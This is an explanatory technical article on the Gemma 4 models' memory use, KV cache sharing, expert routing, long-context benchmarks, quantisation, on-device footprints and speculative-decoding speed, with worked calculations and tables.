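
512 + 128 = 640 numbers, instead of 512 + 512 = 1,024.

That is 62.5% of the original size. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gets the same count in *kv cache calculations*. More generally, the cache shrinks to (1 + p) ÷ 2 of its former size. With ordinary RoPE, p would be 1 and sharing would save nothing in this layout. p-RoPE does not shrink the cache by itself, but it allows sharing to save memory.

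The table adds up the savings for the 31B model at 16 bits, in the order described above.

| Design | Cache at 32,768 tokens | Cache at 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 layers global, 16 key-value heads | 32.2 GB | 257.7 GB |
| 50 layers limited to 1,024 tokens | 6.2 GB | 43.8 GB |
| 4 larger key-value heads in the global layers | 3.5 GB | 22.3 GB |
| Shared keys and values with p = 0.25 | 2.5 GB | 14.3 GB |

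Users don't automatically get the last saving. According to Raschka, the Transformers library still stores full keys and full values separately, so the third row applies to its users.

Google hasn't published a test of how much the sharing reduces quality. The closest evidence is from a paper the Gemma Team cites, *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, by Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026). They trained language models with 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters and found that sharing keys and values worsened perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 3.1%. Those models are much smaller than the 31B, and they shared keys and values in every layer, whereas Gemma 4 does so in one layer out of six.

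The sharing can also cause unexpected results for developers who fine-tune the models. Claude's note points out that a common LoRA recipe for the 26B-A4B targets the value weights, which exist in only 25 of the 30 layers. The software gives no warning about the other five, where any change to the key weights also changes the values.

### Checking Google's memory figure

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* puts the 31B model's cache at 1.10 GB for a 32K context, with each number stored in 8 bits (one byte). The published configuration gives a somewhat higher figure:

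- Global layers: 10 layers × 32,768 tokens × 4 heads × 640 numbers = 0.84 GB
- Local layers: 50 layers × 1,024 tokens × 16 heads × 512 numbers = 0.42 GB

The total is 1.26 GB, 14% more than Google's figure. A difference in units would account for only part of the gap, since the total is still 1.17 binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes each).

Assuming that the global layers store only 512 numbers per head gives a better match, with a total of 1.09 GB. The same assumption gives 0.27 GB for the 26B-A4B, against Google's 0.28 GB, but 0.30 GB for the 12B, for which Google also lists 0.28 GB. Google may therefore have assumed in its memory table that sharing halves the global cache, although the text of the same report gives a reduction of 37.5%. Halving is possible if the software stores only the unrotated version and repeats the rotation whenever it reads the cache, which takes extra computation. The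 Gemma Team doesn't mention doing this.

The assumption of 8 bits matters more to users than this discrepancy, because it halves the size of the cache compared with 16 bits. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* compares four models' output probabilities with 8-bit and 4-bit caches against those with a 16-bit cache. Gemma 4 was sensitive to the lower precision, even though many people regard 8-bit caches as practically lossless. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was not sensitive to it. Someone who needs accurate answers from a long document should therefore use the 16-bit figures to plan memory.

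### What fits on one machine

Google said at launch that either large model fits on one 80 GB H100. The 31B model's 16-bit weights fit, but adding a full context window leaves almost no room. *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup on the two models' memory use, puts the total at about 79 binary gigabytes before overhead and recommends a 96 GB card. On that card, the 26B-A4B could handle eight or nine full-length texts at once.

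With 4-bit weights, the 31B model's cache can take up more memory than the weights themselves. Google's figure of 17.5 GB for the weights, plus 22.3 GB for a full 16-bit cache, makes about 40 GB. An 8-bit cache would bring the total under 30 GB, which could fit on a 32 GB card. On a 24 GB gaming card, the 4-bit weights leave room for a 16-bit cache of roughly 70,000 tokens. Without sliding windows and the reduced number of heads, the same space would hold fewer than 7,000.

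The 26B-A4B has a much smaller cache than the 31B because it has half as many layers and half as many key-value heads in each. The cache for a full context window takes 5.6 GB at 16 bits, even if keys and values are stored separately. Together with 14.4 GB of 4-bit weights, that fits on a 24 GB card. For long documents on consumer hardware, the smaller cache is a bigger advantage over the 31B than the slightly smaller weights.

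These calculations assume that the software deletes old entries from the local layers. In *Gemma 4 on a 5060 Ti*, the hobbyist njannasch describes trying a 256K context on a 16 GB Nvidia gaming card. The card ran out of memory immediately with a setting that kept the full context for every layer, but had 2.7 GB to spare after njannasch removed the setting. For the 26B-A4B at 16 bits, keeping every entry in all 30 layers would take 59 GB instead of 5.6 GB.

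### How the 26B-A4B routes tokens

The experts in the 26B-A4B do not affect the cache. They replace the other main part of each layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself after attention has brought in information from the rest of the text. In each of the 30 layers, the calculation for one token runs as follows:

1. A small set of weights, the router, turns the token's 2,816 numbers into 128 scores, one for each expert.
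2. The software converts the scores into probabilities and selects the eight experts with the highest.
3. Each selected expert processes the token, and the software multiplies its output by a weight based on its probability. An expert with a higher score therefore has more influence on the result.
4. A shared expert, three times the size of the others, processes every token regardless of the scores. Grootendorst explains that it is there to hold general knowledge.
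5. The software adds the outputs together and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 128 experts.

The sizes of the layers show where the figure of 3.8 billion active parameters comes from.

| Part of the model | Weights stored | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 routed experts in each layer | 22.84 billion | 1.43 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.54 billion | 0.54 billion |
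| Attention | 1.11 billion | 1.11 billion |
| Vocabulary table | 0.74 billion | 0.74 billion |
| Total | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion |

About 21 billion weights, 85% of the model, sit idle for any one token, though they still take up memory.

### Google's long-context scores

Fitting a document into memory doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. The Gemma Team tested this with five benchmarks:

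- RULER hides facts in long filler text and asks the model to find or combine them.
- LOFT's text retrieval task asks which of many documents in the context are relevant to a question. The score is the share of relevant documents found.
- GraphWalks lists connections between points in a network and asks the model to follow them over several steps.
- MTOB supplies a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and asks for translations to and from English. The score, chrF, measures how closely the characters match a reference translation.
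- MRCR contains a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, eight in this version, and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one.

Higher scores are better on all five.

| Test and length | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 32K | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 83.0 | 91.1 |
| RULER, 128K | 96.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 86.6 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
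| LOFT, 128K | 79.5 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 50.5 | 8.6 |
| GraphWalks, under 128K | 82.3 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 4.1 | 32.8 |
| MTOB into Kalamang, half the book (about 128K) | 52.9 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 41.0 |
| MTOB into Kalamang, whole book (about 256K) | 54.3 | 48.9 | 41.9 | – | – | – |
| MTOB into English, half the book (about 128K) | 48.6 | 45.0 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| MTOB into English, whole book (about 256K) | 46.2 | 42.7 | 32.9 | – | – | – |
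| MRCR, 128K | 66.4 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 13.5 |

Gemma 4 31B's RULER score fell by less than half a point between 32K and 128K tokens, while Gemma 3 27B's fell by 25 points. The 26B-A4B started slightly ahead of the 31B but lost 7.5 points, as its error rate nearly quadrupled from 2.7% to 10.2%.

The gap between the two large models is wider on harder tests such as MRCR, where the 31B leads the 26B-A4B by 22 points. The 26B-A4B has five global layers and the 31B has ten, which might explain part of the gap, since only global layers can access distant text directly. But the models also differ in total size and number of active weights, and Google hasn't published an experiment that varies one feature at a time.

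MTOB is the only one of these tests that goes beyond 128K tokens. The whole grammar book includes everything in the half-book version, so a model that used its context perfectly should translate at least as well with the whole book. With the whole book, the 31B scored 1.4 points higher in one translation direction and 2.4 points lower in the other. The 26B-A4B and the 12B did worse in both directions, which suggests that the extra text hurt their translations at least as much as it helped.

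The MRCR comparison with Gemma 3 is less fair than the others because the Gemma 4 models wrote out reasoning before they answered, while Google DeepMind's model card marks the Gemma 3 score as "no think". The Gemma Team turned thinking off for the other four tests, and the improvement over Gemma 3 is still very large, most of all on LOFT. This improvement may come more from training than from the changes in the global layers. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka guesses that data and training methods account for much of Gemma 4's general improvement, because the scores changed more than the design did.

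### Independent tests

The most relevant outside test of the large models comes from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through long passages, such as essays by the investor Paul Graham, and asked models to count the records. A correct count requires finding every record and counting each only once. The team ran each setting 30 times, with and without thinking.

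With five records in 20,000 tokens, the 26B-A4B counted correctly in 43% of runs without thinking and 93% with it. Across the twelve models or pairs of models the team compared, thinking raised average accuracy over all lengths up to 20,000 tokens by 28 to 63 percentage points.

To find out why, the researchers looked inside the smaller E4B and a Qwen model. With thinking off, the model's attention spread over all the records at once when it answered, and its internal count was imprecise. With thinking on, the model listed the records one by one, and its attention focused on the next record at each step. This is a reason to turn thinking on when using the 26B-A4B on long documents, although the reasoning takes up space in the context window.

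Thinking doesn't remove the effect of length. Shan and colleagues tested the 31B on passages of up to 100,000 tokens and found that accuracy still fell when a long text contained many records. They offer a simple explanation. If the model misses each record with probability γ, it gets the whole count right with probability

(1 − γ)ᴺ

for N records. A miss rate of 1% gives a correct count of 20 records about 82% of the time, and a miss rate of 3% only 54%. A small loss of reliability at greater length can therefore ruin a task with many steps, even if a test that asks for one fact at a time hardly registers it. The 31B model's nearly flat RULER scores are compatible with this result.

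The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a competing open model, includes RULER scores for the two small models at four lengths up to 64K tokens. E4B's score fell from 91.3 at the shortest length to 84.7 at the longest, and E2B's fell from 87.4 to 78.0. Google's results show the same downward trend.

There is much less evidence about the second half of the 256K window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, none of them a Gemma, at lengths from 8K to a million tokens, using versions of MRCR, GraphWalks and LOFT among other tests. Several models' scores fell sharply just past 128K. Between 128K and 256K, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, from 30.1 to 7.0. Some of those models may have reached the limit of their context windows, which would not happen to the large Gemma 4 models at 256K. But a good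 score at 128K can't replace a test at twice the length, and a user who plans to fill the whole window should try the model on documents of that size first.

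## How do the E2B and E4B models fit on a phone?

On a phone, the weights alone are a problem, whereas the main difficulty for the large models is the memory a long text takes up. E2B's 5.1 billion parameters take up about 10 GB at 16 bits each, more than most phones can spare, yet Google's phone version needs as little as 0.8 GB of working memory for text. Nearly half the parameters belong to lookup tables that can stay in the phone's storage, and Google compresses most of the rest to fewer than three bits each on average. E2B and E4B also share keys and values between layers, which reduces the memory needed for long texts.

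### Per-layer embeddings

A language model starts by looking up each token in an embedding table. The entry is a list of 1,536 numbers in E2B and 2,560 in E4B. An ordinary model looks the token up only once, before the first layer, so the list has to contain everything about the token that later layers might need. E2B and E4B also have tables that hold a separate list of 256 numbers, called a per-layer embedding, for every token in every layer.

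In *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4*, Grootendorst gives the example of the word "cat". One layer's entry might mark it as a noun, and a later layer's might connect it with "pet" and "feline". The actual numbers are set by training and needn't have such tidy meanings.

Raschka's description of the process comes down to four steps for each token:

1. The software looks the token up in the additional tables and gets one list of 256 numbers per layer, so 35 lists in E2B and 42 in E4B.
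2. It multiplies the token's ordinary embedding by a set of weights, which gives a second list for each layer, and adds the two.
3. Each layer runs attention and its feed-forward network as usual. It then uses the result to calculate a "gate", which determines how much of each of the 256 numbers to let through.
4. The layer expands the gated list to full width (1,536 or 2,560 numbers) and adds it to its output.

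The gate makes the lookup sensitive to context. The token "bank" has the same entries in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. But by the time the layer calculates the gate, attention has already brought in information from the surrounding words, so the gate can let through different parts of the entry in each case. Images and sound have no entries of their own. Hugging Face's *Welcome Gemma 4* (2026) explains that their positions use the entry for padding, a neutral filler token.

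To process one token, E2B reads 35 × 256 = 8,960 numbers from the per-layer tables, about 18 KB at 16 bits. It also multiplies by nearly all of its other 2.3 billion weights, about 4.5 GB. At ten tokens a second, E2B would need to read about 180 KB a second from the tables and 45 GB a second from the other weights. A phone's flash storage delivers a few gigabytes a second at best, which is more than enough for the tables but far too slow for the other weights.

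Software can therefore leave the tables in storage and use memory mapping, in which the operating system treats a file as if it were memory and loads each part only when a program reads it. The ordinary embedding table isn't suited to this, because the model also compares the last layer's output with all 262,144 of its entries to score the possible next tokens.

### Counting "effective" parameters

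The per-layer tables have one entry of 256 numbers for each vocabulary item and layer:

- E2B: 262,144 × 35 × 256 = 2.35 billion
- E4B: 262,144 × 42 × 256 = 2.82 billion

The parameter counts in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* agree with this to within rounding, and they show what "effective" leaves out.

| Part of the model | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding table | 400M | 670M |
| Other weights of the language model | 1,870M | 3,940M |
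| Effective parameters | 2,270M | 4,610M |
| Per-layer embeddings | 2,340M | 2,820M |
| Image and audio encoders | 455M | 455M |
| All parameters | 5,065M | 7,885M |

Google gives E4B's effective parameter count as 4.5 billion, slightly less than the sum of its parts. The effective count excludes the encoders, which are included in the total.

The argument for naming the models by their effective parameters is that this count determines whether a phone can run them. E2B does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 2.3 billion parameters, and with suitable software it needs about as much fast memory. The "E" stands for "effective", and Google DeepMind's model card gives both the effective and total counts.

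But the per-layer embeddings are learned weights that affect every answer, and users have to download and store them. The memory saving also disappears if a program loads the whole file into memory. The name confused even Willison, who quoted Google's explanation at launch and added, "I don't entirely understand that". The compressed files he downloaded for the "2B" and "4B" models were still 4.41 GB and 6.33 GB.

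Google hasn't shown how much the extra parameters improve the answers. Raschka would like to see E2B compared with ordinary models of 2.3 and 5.1 billion parameters, and writes that until then people have to take Google's word that the design is worthwhile. The name E2B is a fair guide to the resources needed to run the model, but it understates the model's size. E2B has more than twice as many parameters as an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, which matters when comparing their scores.

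### Two memory figures for E2B

The technical report lists 4.6 GB for E2B at 16 bits, while Google's documentation lists 11.4 GB. Both follow from the parameter counts:

- Technical report: 2.3 billion effective parameters × 2 bytes = 4.6 GB.
- Documentation: 5.1 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 10.2 GB, or 9.5 binary gigabytes. Adding 20% for overhead gives 11.4.

The lower figure is for text only, with the per-layer tables kept in storage. The higher figure is for everything in memory, including the encoders. A developer who loads the complete 16-bit model on a graphics card should plan for the higher figure. Neither figure applies directly to phones, which use a compressed version.

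### Sharing keys and values between layers

The KV cache stores keys and values for earlier tokens, normally with a separate set for each layer. In E2B, the last 20 of the 35 layers reuse keys and values calculated by the first 15. In E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse those calculated by the first 24. Both ratios come from the technical report.

A layer can only reuse keys and values from a layer of its own type, local or global. E2B has four local layers, with a window of 512 tokens, for every global layer. Layer 14 is the last local layer with its own keys and values, and layer 15 is the last global one. All later local layers use layer 14's keys and values, and all later global layers use layer 15's. In E4B, which has five local layers for every global one, layers 23 and 24 have this role. Each layer still calculates its own queries, so it can attend to different tokens from the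 layer whose keys and values it reuses.

Raschka estimates that sharing saves about 2.7 GB for E2B and 6 GB for E4B at 128K tokens and 16 bits. The actual saving is smaller, because the estimate assumes that every layer keeps the whole text, while the local layers keep only 512 tokens. The table gives the cache size at 16 bits, calculated from the models' published settings and taking the sliding windows into account.

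| Model and text length | Every layer has its own keys and values | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, 32,768 tokens | 0.48 GB | 0.21 GB |
| E2B, 131,072 tokens | 1.89 GB | 0.81 GB |
| E4B, 32,768 tokens | 0.98 GB | 0.56 GB |
| E4B, 131,072 tokens | 3.79 GB | 2.17 GB |

Sharing thus cuts the cache by 57% in E2B and 43% in E4B. It also saves computation, since the layers that reuse keys and values don't compute their own.

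For 32K tokens at 8 bits, the technical report lists a cache of 0.05 GB for E2B and 0.14 GB for E4B, but the models' settings give 0.10 and 0.28 GB. Google's figures for the large models seem to assume that each head stores a single list for both key and value. The same assumption reproduces the E2B and E4B figures, but it can't be right for these models, because the report states that they don't reuse keys as values, and Google's configuration file for E4B has the option switched off. The published figures for the two models are therefore probably half of what they should be, although the difference is small compared with the size of the weights.

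Sharing constrains the borrowing layers, which have to work with keys and values that also serve other layers. Hugging Face describes the effect on quality as minimal but gives no measurements, and Google hasn't published a comparison with and without sharing. Raschka cites a 2024 paper by Brandon and colleagues, which found that the loss of quality can be minimal in small models. E2B's settings on Hugging Face also turn on double-width feed-forward networks, which E4B doesn't use. Google may have added them to make up for lost capacity, since E2B shares keys and values in a larger fraction of its layers.

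### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores one scale for each group of weights. To restore a weight, the software multiplies the whole number by the scale. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7, while two bits can represent only four, such as −2 to 1. The table shows the effect on a group of four weights, with a scale of 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.4 at 2 bits.

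| Original weight | 4-bit number | Restored weight | 2-bit number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −0.27 | −3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.8 | −2 | −0.8 |

If the model multiplies each of these weights by 1 and adds the results, the correct answer is −0.34, but the 4-bit weights give −0.40 and the 2-bit weights give −0.80. In a real layer, many such errors partly cancel out, but rounding to 2 bits still makes the output far less accurate than rounding to 4.

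Quantisation-aware training reduces this damage. During training, the software keeps a precise copy of every weight but calculates with rounded values, so it can measure the errors that the rounded model makes and adjust the precise copies to reduce them. If training moves the second weight in the table from −0.27 to −0.19, for example, it rounds to 0 at 2 bits instead of −0.4. This is further from the original weight, but the sum becomes −0.40, much closer to the correct −0.34.

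Google had already used this method for Gemma 3. It reduced the 4B model from 8 GB to 2.6 GB, according to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*.

### The two formats

Google offers all five models in the Q4_0 format, which many programs for running models on personal computers can read. It divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own 16-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. An unusually large weight forces a coarse scale on its whole block, so using small blocks limits the harm to the 31 other weights in that block.

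The mobile format, available only for E2B and E4B, uses a mixture of 2-bit and 4-bit weights. All the weights that contribute to one output number, called a channel, share a single scale, so there are fewer scales to store and process. The format also rounds activations, the intermediate results that pass through the network, to 8 bits. Google fixes the activation scales in advance so the phone doesn't have to calculate them as it runs. Judging by the memory figures, Google compressed E2B much more than E4B, to about 2.8 bits per effective parameter compared with about 4.

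The next table lists the memory each model's weights take up, in gigabytes. The quantised figures from the technical report are for the mobile format of E2B and E4B and the Q4_0 format of the other models.

| Model | Report, 16-bit | Report, quantised | Documentation, 16-bit | Documentation, 8-bit | Documentation, Q4_0 | Documentation, mobile (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
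| E4B | 9.0 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 12B | 24.0 | 7.65 | 26.7 | 13.4 | 6.7 | – |
| 26B-A4B | 52.0 | 16.2 | 57.7 | 28.8 | 14.4 | – |
| 31B | 64.0 | 19.2 | 69.9 | 34.9 | 17.5 | – |

By the report's figures, quantisation shrinks E2B by 83%, E4B by 74% and the three larger models by about 70%. Much of E2B's apparent drop from 11.4 to 0.84 GB in the documentation comes from leaving the per-layer tables and the encoders out of the second number. With the image and audio parts included, the documentation lists 1.1 GB for E2B and 2.5 GB for E4B.

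For the three larger models, the report's quantised figures are higher than the documentation's, even though only the documentation adds 20% for overhead. The documentation's Q4_0 figures match a calculation that uses exactly 4 bits per weight and ignores the scales. The report's figures work out at about 5 bits per weight, probably because some parts of the models keep a higher precision. Willison's 19.89 GB compressed copy of the 31B was also closer to the report's figure. If the weights take up 19.2 GB, a 24 GB graphics card has room for a 16-bit cache of just under 50,000 tokens, rather than the roughly 70,000 calculated from the documentation's figure.

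### Memory use on actual phones

According to LiteRT Community's model page for the phone version of E2B, *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, 0.8 GB of weights must be in memory, while the software maps 1.12 GB of embeddings from storage. The whole file is 2.58 GB, and E4B's is 3.65 GB. The image and audio parts load only when an app needs them.

A running model needs memory for more than its weights. Google measured peak memory with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer.

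| Device and processor | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung S26 Ultra, main processor | 1.7 GB | 3.3 GB |
| iPhone 17 Pro, main processor | 0.6 GB | 1.0 GB |
| iPhone 17 Pro, graphics processor | 1.5 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | 1.5 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Windows laptop, main processor | 3.5 GB | 9.4 GB |

The results vary partly because each operating system counts memory differently. The 0.6 GB on the iPhone is less than the size of the weights alone, so it evidently excludes some of the mapped file. More realistic figures for planning a phone app are about 1.5 to 1.7 GB for E2B and 3 to 3.5 GB for E4B. Both phones in the test are expensive recent models, and E4B would be a tight fit on a cheaper phone with 6 GB of memory in total.

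These tests also used a context of only 2,048 tokens. The phone version of E2B supports up to 32K tokens, a quarter of the model's advertised 128K window, so you can't rely on it to process a whole novel.

For finished Android apps, the same page recommends the copy that Android provides as Gemini Nano on supported phones, so each app doesn't have to include its own 2.58 GB file. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in July Google also released a version of E2B for the AI processor in its Pixel phones.

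### How much quality does quantisation cost?

Google has published no benchmark scores that compare the quantised Gemma 4 models with the 16-bit ones. It claims "minimal impact on quality" in the technical report, and says in the documentation that models trained this way perform "nearly identically" to the originals. It gives no figures for either claim and doesn't distinguish between the formats, although the example above shows why 2-bit weights are much riskier than 4-bit ones.

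There is little outside evidence on how much quality the compressed models keep. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT*, a guide by a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, says the 4-bit versions have "near original performance" and use about 72% less memory. TheStageAI, which compresses models for Apple devices, made 2.72 GB and 3.27 GB versions of E4B from Google's quantisation-trained weights. It recommends the larger one for keeping more of the original's quality, which implies that the smaller one loses some. Both companies distribute such models and so have an interest in them. The localbench tests described earlier varied the precision of the cache, not of the weights.

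There seem to be no independent measurements of the mobile format. This matters most for E2B, the smallest and most heavily compressed model. Its published 16-bit scores may overstate how well it performs on a phone, so a developer should test the mobile file itself on the intended task.

### What Google kept from Gemma 3n

Gemma 4's small models took their names, per-layer embeddings and shared cache from Gemma 3n, and their total sizes are about the same as those of the Gemma 3n models. The settings in the Gemma documentation's *Gemma3n E4B* show per-layer embeddings of 256 numbers, as in Gemma 4, and cache sharing in 42.9% of the layers, the same fraction as in Gemma 4's E4B. Gemma 4's E2B shares the cache in 57% of its layers.

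Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025) wrote in *Introducing Gemma 3n* that the older E2B and E4B models could run in as little as 2 GB and 3 GB of memory. In Gemma 4's mobile format, they need 1.1 GB and 2.5 GB, so E2B's memory use has fallen much more than E4B's. Gemma 3n moved the per-layer embeddings from the graphics processor's memory to the main processor's. That helps on a desktop with a separate graphics card, but a phone's processors generally share the same memory, so a phone saves more when the embeddings stay in storage.

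Google dropped some of Gemma 3n's more complicated features, including AltUp, which carries a wider list of numbers between layers but fully processes only part of it at each layer. Hugging Face's launch post calls the omitted features "complex or inconclusive".

Gemma 3n also had a nested structure called MatFormer, after Russian matryoshka dolls. Google trained E2B as a part of E4B that could also run on its own. Developers could extract models of intermediate size by narrowing the feed-forward networks and skipping some layers. Google hoped that a phone would eventually be able to switch between the two sizes during use, depending on its workload.

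Gemma 4 appears to have dropped this structure. Google hasn't announced the change, but the technical report doesn't mention MatFormer and lists separate training set-ups, with 4,096 chips for E2B and 6,144 for E4B. E4B also passes 2,560 numbers from layer to layer, compared with 1,536 in E2B, and the two models arrange their local and global layers differently. Narrower feed-forward networks and skipped layers can't explain these differences. A developer who finds E4B slightly too large for a phone therefore can't trim it to an intermediate size, as with Gemma 3n, and must either compress it further or use the much smaller E2B.

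## How fast do the models run on real hardware?

A model that fits in a device's memory can still run slowly. E2B generates about 50 tokens per second on the best phones of 2026, several times faster than people read, but only 8 or 9 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. On most devices, memory speed is the main obstacle, and Google released its drafters to get around it.

### The memory limit

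To write one token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. Each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition, so a modern processor spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. For a graphics card with 1,000 GB/s, about the bandwidth of Nvidia's RTX 4090, the limits with 4-bit weights are:

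- 31B: 1,000 ÷ 19.2 GB = 52 tokens per second
- 26B-A4B: 1,000 ÷ 2.8 GB = 357 tokens per second

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives both sizes. The 26B-A4B takes up 16.2 GB in this format, but the card reads only 2.8 GB per token because the model's router selects few experts.

Real speeds are lower, partly because the card must also read the KV cache. With a full context window and a 16-bit cache, the 31B reads another 22.3 GB per token, which cuts its limit to 24 tokens per second. The 26B-A4B reads another 5.6 GB, and its limit falls to 119. Memory also rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth, and the processor loses time between the many small steps of each pass.

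These fixed delays matter most for small models. By the same formula, an RTX 4090 could generate 1,250 tokens per second with the phone version of E2B and 435 with E4B, but Google measured 143 and 91.

A model reads a prompt faster than it writes because it can process all the prompt's tokens together. Each weight fetched from memory is then used for hundreds of tokens, so arithmetic becomes the limit on speed. On a Samsung S26 Ultra's graphics processor, E2B reads 3,808 tokens per second but writes only 52. The chip designer Arm tested E2B with SME2, processor instructions that speed up this kind of arithmetic. SME2 made reading 5.5 times faster on average and writing at most 1.6 times faster, according to Spinelli's *Gemma 4 on Arm*.

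Arithmetic, rather than memory, can limit speed even when a model is writing text. In *Taking a look at Gemma 4 E2B (QAT)* (2026), the developer pt13762104 concluded that it did so on a GTX 1660 Ti, an older gaming card.

### Speculative decoding

The drafters make use of the processor's idle time. The technique, speculative decoding, comes from earlier work by Google researchers and has four steps:

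1. The drafter proposes the next few tokens one after another.
2. The main model processes all the proposed tokens in a single pass and calculates its own probabilities for each position.
3. The software goes through the proposals in order and accepts them until it rejects one.
4. It replaces the rejected token with one from the main model. If it accepts every proposal, the same pass supplies one additional token.

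Checking tokens is faster than writing them. The main model can't write a token until the previous one is in place, so writing five tokens takes five passes, each of which reads the weights. When the drafter has already supplied the tokens, the main model can check them together and read the weights once.

The rule for accepting tokens keeps the main model's probabilities intact. Suppose the main model gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The drafter proposes "tea" too often, so the software accepts it with a probability of only 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%, which makes "tea" the result in 60% of all cases. It always accepts "coffee", which adds 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases it has rejected "tea" and chooses "coffee" instead, for a total of 40%. In general, the software accepts a token with probability

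min(1, main model's probability ÷ drafter's probability)

and draws any replacement from the tokens that the drafter underrated, in proportion to the shortfall. A poor drafter therefore costs time but doesn't change the distribution of answers.

The gain depends on how often the software accepts a proposal. If it accepts each one with probability a, and the drafter proposes g tokens at a time, the expected number of tokens per pass is

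1 + a + a² + … + aᵍ = (1 − aᵍ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, the result is 3.36 tokens. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises it only to 4.33, because a rejection discards all the draft tokens after it. With a = 0.5 and g = 4, the result is 1.94 tokens.

The 31B model's drafter has 500 million parameters, 1.6% as many as the main model, so four drafting steps add roughly 7% to the time each pass takes. With an acceptance rate of 80%, the model would run about 3.1 times as fast. Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* advertises "up to a 3x speedup", which would require acceptance rates of about 80% in the best cases.

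### How Gemma 4's drafters work

The drafters are small because they reuse much of the main model's work. Each drafter has four layers. It combines the main model's last-layer output from the previous step with the embedding of the latest token, then compresses the result to 256 numbers for E2B and E4B or 1,024 for the 26B-A4B and 31B. Its attention uses the main model's KV cache, so it doesn't need to process the prompt itself.

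Without a shortcut, choosing a token would take the most computation of any part of drafting for the two smallest models. Scoring all 262,144 vocabulary entries against a list of 256 numbers takes 67 million multiplications, and E2B's whole drafter has 76 million parameters. Google grouped similar tokens into clusters to reduce this work. *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction*, also from Google, explains that the drafter picks the most promising clusters, then scores only the tokens in them. That leaves 4,096 candidates and about a million multiplications. If the right token isn't among them, the main model, which still scores the whole vocabulary, rejects the draft and supplies its own token. The Gemma Team reports a "similar acceptance rate" with the shortcut but gives no figures.

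Drafting helps the 26B-A4B less, because different tokens may use different experts. If five tokens were each routed independently to 8 of the 128 experts, they would use about 35 in total, and the pass would read about 2.3 times as many weights as for one token. That would reduce a gain of 3.36 times to less than 1.5. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than this. Still, Google warns that the drafter may bring no speed-up when the model serves one request at a time on hardware without good parallelism. On Apple's chips, Google needed four to eight simultaneous requests to get a gain of up to 2.2 times, so the drafter may not speed up this model for a single user with a Mac. In Google's demonstration on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, the drafter halved the wait.

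Google reports that the drafter speeds up the small models by up to 2.2 times on phones' graphics processors and 1.5 times on their main processors. For E2B on a main processor, Google recommends the drafter only for tasks such as rewriting, summarising and coding, because it can slightly slow free-form writing. A main processor has less spare capacity for checking the drafter's predictions, and free-form text is presumably harder to predict than a summary, which repeats much of its source.

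### Measured speeds

Google measured the two small models using its own software, LiteRT-LM, with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer. In the table, "delay" is the time until the first token appears, excluding model loading, and "speed" is the number of tokens per second after that. The S26 Ultra reached 52 tokens per second without the drafter.

| Device and processor | E2B delay | E2B speed | E4B delay | E4B speed |
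|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung S26 Ultra, main | 1.8 s | 47 | 5.3 s | 18 |
| Samsung S26 Ultra, graphics | 0.3 s | 52 | 0.8 s | 22 |
| iPhone 17 Pro, main | 1.9 s | 25 | 6.5 s | 10 |
| iPhone 17 Pro, graphics | 0.3 s | 56 | 0.9 s | 25 |
| Windows laptop (Intel Lunar Lake), graphics | 0.3 s | 48 | 0.9 s | 25 |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Max), graphics | 0.1 s | 160 | 0.4 s | 101 |
| Desktop with Nvidia RTX 4090, graphics | 0.1 s | 143 | 0.2 s | 91 |
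| Raspberry Pi 5 (16 GB), main | 7.8 s | 8 | 20.5 s | 3 |

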